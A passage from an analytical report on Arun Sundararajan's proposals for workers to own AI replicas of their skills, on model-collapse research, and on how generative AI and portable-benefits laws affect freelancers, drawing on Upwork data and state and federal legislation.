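Sundararajan has proposed three remedies. In 2023 he told The Core that people should own any replica trained specifically to reproduce part of them, and have a joint claim on what it produces. In the 2024 essay he suggested that lawmakers might redraw the line in copyright between style and expression, or could require a market that gives workers a capital stake in systems "trained exclusively on their data". A surgeon or factory worker might then agree to have their skill copied and retire on the returns. In 2016 he had argued for spreading the ownership of capital, and this extends that argument to skill.

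Changing copyright law would help musicians and authors most, but it is the hardest change to limit. Copyright protects a particular song or novel but not its style, because later artists learn by imitating earlier ones. A law that gave a novelist control over a style could restrict human imitators as well as machines. Sundararajan acknowledged that there was little precedent for finding the right balance.

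The first problem for employees is that companies typically own the training data, because they own everything staff produce on the job, as Fortune (2024) noted in discussing AI agents that act as a "digital mini-me". Sundararajan could answer that owning an employee's emails is different from owning the ability to write them, and that the law never had to separate the two. But even if the law gave employees a right to that ability, an employer could make new hires sign it away. Who benefits would then depend on bargaining power, and a star sales executive has far more of it than a support agent.

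Employers also have a case for ownership, since a sales executive's skill comes partly from the company's training, customers and colleagues. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, argues in *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* that every organization should own the "learning loop" that encodes its institutional knowledge. He worries that a few AI systems will capture the returns from whole industries' knowledge, much as Sundararajan fears that employers will capture the returns from a worker's. Tech Policy Press has published the opposite view, that a digital twin is an extension of the person and should belong to that person. Bloor Research's *Digital twinning* notes that today's contracts don't address the question, and advises workers to ask for royalties or the right to opt out.

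Sundararajan himself pointed out that it can be hard to measure how much one person's data contributed to an AI system's output, and harder still to write a contract about it. Limiting the stake to systems trained on a single person avoids dividing the proceeds among thousands of people, but it also makes the rule easy to escape, because a company could train one assistant on two sales executives instead of one. The customer-support assistant learned from many agents at once, so the best evidence that AI can transfer skill comes from a system his proposed market would not cover. Extending the rule to pooled data would bring back the measurement problem. Wu and Sundararajan were still looking for a way around it in 2025, when they named fractional ownership of intellectual property as a direction for future research.

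Ownership could also hurt novices. The weakest support agents improved the most, and agents with less than six months' experience became less likely to quit, though the estimate for quitting is less reliable. If top agents could forbid the use of their chats, newcomers would lose that help. A right to payment without a right to refuse would do less damage and fits Sundararajan's hope that AI will give people skills they lack, but someone would still have to set the price.

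### What the law protects so far

Sundararajan told The Core that it should be illegal to create someone's digital twin without consent or to misuse a person's likeness or voice. American lawmakers have concentrated on likeness and voice. On June 18, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act. Donaldson (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* that the bill would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorized replicas.

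S&P Global (2026) reported that the bill was on its way to the full Senate in late June, with support from Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology firms. Three Republican senators who voted for it had raised concerns about free speech, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

Of Sundararajan's examples, the bill would help the musician most, but only against songs that imitate the musician's own voice. It would not cover a new song in the same style with a different singer, or a novel in an author's style. It would cover a sales twin that phoned customers in the executive's voice, but not one that told a new hire what to write. It would not cover the foundry worker's movements or the surgeon's technique, because they are neither a voice nor a face. The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas, as Piracy Monitor notes, which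 might make it harder for a state to pass a broader law.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, which can include an employee's emails and recorded calls. Tech Policy Press cites its principle of data minimization, under which an organization should collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. A former employee might use this principle to object to a twin, but it would not give them a share of the income from the twin. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give people a right against realistic digital imitations of their body, face and voice. Like the similar American bill, the proposal does not cover skill.

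### Whether AI needs people to keep learning

Sundararajan also argues that progress in AI itself could suffer if people cannot earn from their skills. Fewer people would acquire those skills, and developers would run short of human work to train on. He warned that this could lead to model collapse, a sharp loss of quality when too little of a model's training data comes from people.

Researchers have produced model collapse in experiments under fairly strict conditions. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next version on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation, and rare material disappeared first. Quality fell much less when they kept a tenth of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models avoided collapse when machine-made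 data was added to human data instead of replacing it.

Existing books and emails will remain even if people write fewer new ones, so a collapse as severe as the one in the *Nature* experiment seems unlikely. Wu and Sundararajan wrote in May 2025 that a shortage of data and "the specter of 'model collapse'" were increasingly limiting general-purpose AI. Models have kept improving quickly since then.

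A shortage of new knowledge is the more plausible danger. A support assistant can't learn from old chats about a tax rule that changed last month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that top agents came to follow the assistant's suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work, and they warned that future versions would have fewer original solutions to learn from. Agents who started with a later version gained as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one, so the researchers saw no decline during the study, but it was too short to show whether one would come later.

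Economists have begun to study the human side of this, for example in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). Daron Acemoglu told The Weekly Show that there is no way yet to ensure that students who can get answers from AI still become experts in anything. The outage results are more encouraging, although those agents practiced their job every day while using the assistant.

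Sundararajan thought that preserving human dignity and speeding up AI might both require workers to own their twins. But even if AI needs fresh human skill, a company can get it without such ownership by paying a few experts to keep its system current. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centers already have skilled agents review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. That gives those agents a reason to keep learning, but it offers nothing to the many others whose past work the system has already absorbed.

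## Freelancers, AI-equipped small businesses and portable benefits

Sundararajan also sees AI that can reproduce a skill as a great benefit to people who never had it. In 2024 he told Lahiri that one of generative AI's biggest promises was "an entirely new generation of micro entrepreneurs", including health care workers, financial analysts, educators, legal aides and creatives. He said many people have the ideas and motivation for such a business but lack the technical or creative skills, which AI could supply. He also expected the opportunities to attract people who had never meant to start a business.

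### What AI adds to the business of one

The idea of many small owners comes from his forecast about platforms. Airbnb found guests for people who already had a spare room, while generative AI is supposed to give people skills they lack. For example, a hypothetical retired nurse who wants to sell first-aid courses to small companies could use AI to draft the lessons, build a website and do the accounts, rather than learn to do these things or pay for them. AI won't necessarily find any customers, so the nurse may still need a platform and have to accept its fees and rules. In health care and law, much of the work also requires a license.

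An Airbnb host owns a home that rivals can't use, while the nurse rents the same AI as every competitor and owns a reputation, some customers and years of experience. In the 2024 essay, Sundararajan argued that AI could make skills widely available and turn millions of people into entrepreneurs, but only if people kept some ownership of their expertise. Otherwise, skills could end up "commoditized and centralized excessively", and people would earn little from having learned them.

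Sundararajan's proposal to give workers a stake in AI trained on their individual data wouldn't help a copywriter whose clients use a general chatbot. The price of a skill can fall simply because software makes it cheap for everyone, no matter who owns that software.

People do use AI for work outside their own occupation. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, cites an earlier OpenAI study of work-related ChatGPT messages. Among messages about occupation-specific tasks, 43.5 percent concerned an occupation other than the user's own. That fits Sundararajan's idea, but it doesn't show that people are starting businesses in those occupations. An accountant can ask ChatGPT about a contract without starting a legal business. There appears to be no reliable count of one-person businesses that exist because of AI,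 and private counts of freelancers don't separate out those who are in business because of it.

### How the same tool lowers a freelancer's price

Suppose a copywriter charges $200 for a product page that takes four hours, and AI cuts the time to one hour. If the price holds, the copywriter now earns $200 an hour. But clients can use the same AI to write the page themselves, and people who couldn't write well before can offer to do it for less. If the price falls to $60, the copywriter still earns more per hour than before, but needs more than three times as many orders to make the same income.

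Interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) suggest this pressure is real. Most used generative AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. When clients also know the tools, the price comes to reflect the shorter time the work takes. Thirty interviews can't show how far prices have fallen, but they explain why a freelancer might adopt a tool that hurts freelancers as a group.

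### Early results from freelance marketplaces

Online marketplaces show the effects of AI early because clients buy one project at a time. In a 2024 paper, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared freelancers in exposed services, such as copyediting and proofreading, with those in services that the early tools were unlikely to affect. Their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, reports that the exposed freelancers got about 2 percent fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5 percent less. The effects were the same size for freelancers exposed to the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The data covered only six to eight months after the releases, and the losses were still growing. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023), which used a similar method, also found that demand fell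 substantially in the affected parts of the market.

Hui and colleagues found that freelancers with the best records lost more than others in the same occupation. They suggest that AI narrowed the quality gap between these freelancers and cheaper ones, so clients saw less reason to pay extra. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) calls the evidence for larger losses at the top suggestive, but also finds that a strong record gave no protection. Sundararajan feared that digital twins of star employees would cause them similar losses, but the freelancers' losses occurred without digital twins.

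Other research found gains for some freelancers as well as losses for others. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell for writing and translation, most sharply for short jobs. In work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that web developers completed more work and earned more after ChatGPT appeared.

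The result for novices is awkward for Sundararajan, because his new micro-entrepreneurs start without the skill. A novice may come close to an expert in jobs that AI can mostly do, but clients need to hire fewer people for those jobs, and they seem to prefer experts for jobs that still take judgment.

### The newest figures from Upwork

Chin and colleagues sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work and compared them with job posts. Content writing accounted for 14.5 percent of the conversations but about 1.3 percent of posts in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and late 2025, 43 of 63 categories changed as one would expect if clients were doing more of the work themselves. Categories with heavy ChatGPT use relative to their original share of Upwork posts lost share, and those with lighter use gained it. The other 20 did not fit this pattern, so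 substitution explains only part of the change.

The most recent year shows large differences even between similar kinds of work:

| Category on Upwork | Change in share of job posts, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 percentage points |
| Video and animation | +1.38 |
| Quality-assurance testing | +0.58 |
| Corporate and contract law | +0.49 |
| Data analysis and testing | −0.29 |
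| Data entry and transcription | −0.30 |
| Content writing | −0.57 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

Among the occupations Sundararajan named, legal work and video gained share, though the legal posts may be for qualified lawyers rather than newly equipped legal aides. Writing, illustration, data analysis and financial planning lost share. Health care and teaching are not among the 30 categories with the largest changes.

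A category can also gain share while its number of posts falls. Chin and colleagues note that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of all Upwork posts over two years, so the total was falling too.

Web development lost the most share, although earlier research counted it among the winners. It makes up under half a percent of the ChatGPT conversations, but clients may be building sites with specialized coding tools, which a sample of those conversations could miss. Data entry has also lost share, though Hui and colleagues had expected the early tools to have little effect on it. The kinds of freelance work that are safe from AI seem to change within a few years.

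Work that involves AI looks more promising. Chin and colleagues count a post as AI-related if it asks for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output. Fixed-price budgets for these projects are about 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same category and month. Posted hourly rates are only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts work about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The extra money seems to come mostly from bigger projects rather than higher hourly pay. Clients who order AI work may also differ from other clients. Both OpenAI and Upwork have a commercial interest in showing that AI and freelancers go well together.

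AI-related posts also contain slightly more tasks than others, an average of 3.35 compared with 3.19, and more often combine tasks that clients rarely bought together before generative AI. One post might ask for AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics. These clients are buying somewhat broader packages than the single tasks Sundararajan had in mind in 2017. That probably favors a freelancer who already knows the field and can deliver a finished product over a newcomer who relies on AI for one skill.

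*From Producing to Validating* adds a longer-term worry. Freelancers whose prices fall have less time to learn anything deeply, so they rely more on AI, and the skills that set them apart weaken further. This effect has been argued for but not measured. But freelancers whose skills fall behind usually have no employer to pay for training, as an employee might.

### Separating benefits from the job

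Sundararajan was concerned about the lack of protection for freelancers long before ChatGPT. In the Guardian article *The ‘gig economy’ is coming. What will it mean for work?*, Sundararajan (2015) argued for a safety net that independent workers could use more easily, and for "decoupling it from salaried jobs". In another article that September, excerpted in NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Professor Arun Sundararajan examines the future of work* (2015), he listed health insurance, paid vacations and stable incomes among the things at risk. He thought the problem was especially acute in the United States and Britain, where such benefits often depend on a full-time job.

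A person with several clients may earn as much as an employee and still get none of these benefits, because none of the clients is their employer. Portable benefits are meant to solve this with an account or insurance that belongs to the worker. Millions of people already work independently, so the argument for portable benefits doesn't depend on growth in independent work, which has been slower than Sundararajan forecast.

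Suppose a freelance designer earns $2,000 a month from a publisher, $1,200 from a restaurant chain and $800 from a charity. If each client pays an extra 4 percent into the designer's benefits account, the account receives $80, $48 and $32, or $160 a month in total. If the restaurant chain leaves, its past contributions stay in the account and the other two clients together keep paying $112 a month. But if contributions are voluntary and only the publisher contributes, the account receives $80 a month.

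### What the states provide

In 2024 Sundararajan wrote that many states, "including Washington and California", had made benefits more portable. Both states have concentrated on people who work through apps. A 2022 Washington law gives ride-hailing drivers minimum pay per trip, paid sick leave and workers' compensation. In California, voters approved Proposition 22 in 2020. It keeps app-based drivers as contractors but guarantees them accident insurance and 120 percent of the minimum wage for the time they spend on trips and deliveries. Drivers who spend more than 15 hours a week on trips and deliveries also get money toward health insurance.

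These rules provide real benefits but don't fully separate them from the company. In California each company counts only the hours on its own app, so a driver who spends ten hours a week on trips for each of two apps can miss the health payment from both. Freelance designers get nothing from either law. Both states do let self-employed people opt in to state paid family leave by paying premiums, which is closer to what Sundararajan proposed in 2015. In its October 2026 report *Self-Employed Workers’ Access to State Paid Leave Programs in 2026*, the think tank Center for American Progress credits states with leading the way on such coverage but calls on them to improve it and make it easier to get.

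A different model, the state portable-benefits law, spread in 2025 and 2026. Gibson (2026), in *Independent Contractor Misclassification and Compliance News July 2026*, a newsletter from the contractor-services company MBO Partners, lists nine states with such laws: Alabama, Georgia, Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah, West Virginia and Wyoming. The laws give businesses a safe harbor, meaning that paying into a contractor's account doesn't count as evidence that the contractor is an employee. In Alabama, the account can fund health, life or income insurance or a pension, according to Thomson Reuters' *Alabama Establishes Portable Benefit Accounts for Independent Contractors*, and contributions are deductible from state income tax. The law firm Fisher Phillips stresses that contributions there are voluntary for businesses.

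Trials suggest that the accounts stay small. Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash-Backed Policy on Driver Benefits Spreads Across States* (2026) reports that 5,500 drivers in a Georgia pilot built up an average of $163 each over six months, mostly from DoorDash's contribution of 4 percent of earnings. That implies average delivery earnings of about $4,100 over the period, assuming DoorDash contributed all of the money and nobody withdrew any. Four percent of a side income is too little to buy health insurance. Drivers in the Georgia and Pennsylvania pilots mostly used the money for emergency savings or time off.

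Congress is considering a similar safe harbor. The *Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act* (2025), which Senator Bill Cassidy introduced with three other Republicans, would stop courts and agencies from considering benefits when they decide whether someone is an employee under federal law. It would not require anyone to pay for benefits. In a 2026 letter, Cassidy and other supporters said the bill was still moving through the legislative process.

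The rules that separate contractors from employees are also changing. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Final Rule* (2026), announced on November 19, replaces the 2024 test for federal wage law with one much like the department's 2021 version. The new test is based on whether workers are in business for themselves or depend economically on an employer. It does not change federal tax law or state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the rule and said clearer terms would help sole proprietors find clients. The labor federation NJ AFL-CIO had warned that the proposed version would make it easier to label workers as contractors and that millions of them would lose legal protections.

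### Do portable benefits lock in weaker protection?

Labor advocates think the safe harbors protect companies more than workers. The National Employment Law Project's *Workers Need Real Portable Benefits and Access to Foundational Employment Rights* argues that benefits can be a sign that a worker depends on a company and is under its control. If courts have to ignore them, a driver who should be an employee loses a piece of evidence and may lose the minimum wage, overtime pay and unemployment insurance as a result.

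The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers need real security and flexibility, not pro-employer portable benefits proposals* calls the result a second-tier status. The institute estimates that a truck-driving job is worth $60,498 a year to an employee, but $38,965 to a contractor who earns the same wage without benefits or supplemental pay. A 4 percent contribution would add about $1,560, closing only 7 percent of that gap. The comparison leaves out that some contractors can charge more to make up for missing benefits, but a driver who accepts whatever fare an app offers can't. The institute also points out that federal wage law allows flexible hours, so workers can have them without being contractors.

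In *Portable Benefits and the Future of Retirement Access for Independent Workers*, Palagashvili, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, replies by citing the official finding that about 80 percent of independent workers prefer their arrangement. She argues that turning contractors into employees reduces the work available to them, and that fear of lawsuits keeps willing companies from contributing to contractors' benefits. Only 22 percent of people who earn mainly from nontraditional work had taken part in a workplace retirement savings plan in the previous year.

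The Economic Policy Institute cites a survey in which 79 percent would prefer one stable full-time job to several flexible ones. The two figures are compatible because they come from different questions, and the 80 percent describes people whose main job is already independent. Neither figure covers a third possibility, a flexible job with full employee rights.

The two sides mostly have different workers in mind. A designer with three clients is plainly running a business and loses nothing from a safe harbor. A driver whose app sets the fare and can cut off access to work has a much stronger claim to be an employee. The federal bill treats both alike. Wisconsin's bill, which Governor Tony Evers vetoed in 2025, would have gone further by excluding app-based drivers from state employment rights, according to The Hill's *App-Based Workers Need Real Rights, Not ‘Portable Benefits’ Gimmicks*.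 Bills in Massachusetts and New Jersey would instead require companies to contribute, which fits Sundararajan's aim better than relying on voluntary contributions.

Even compulsory contributions would do little for freelancers who lose work to AI. A client who replaces a copywriter with ChatGPT stops paying into the copywriter's account, so contributions shrink just as the copywriter needs help. In his 2024 essay, Sundararajan mentioned guaranteed income and other ways of funding a safety net, but did not choose among them. Public funding would at least not depend on freelancers keeping their clients.
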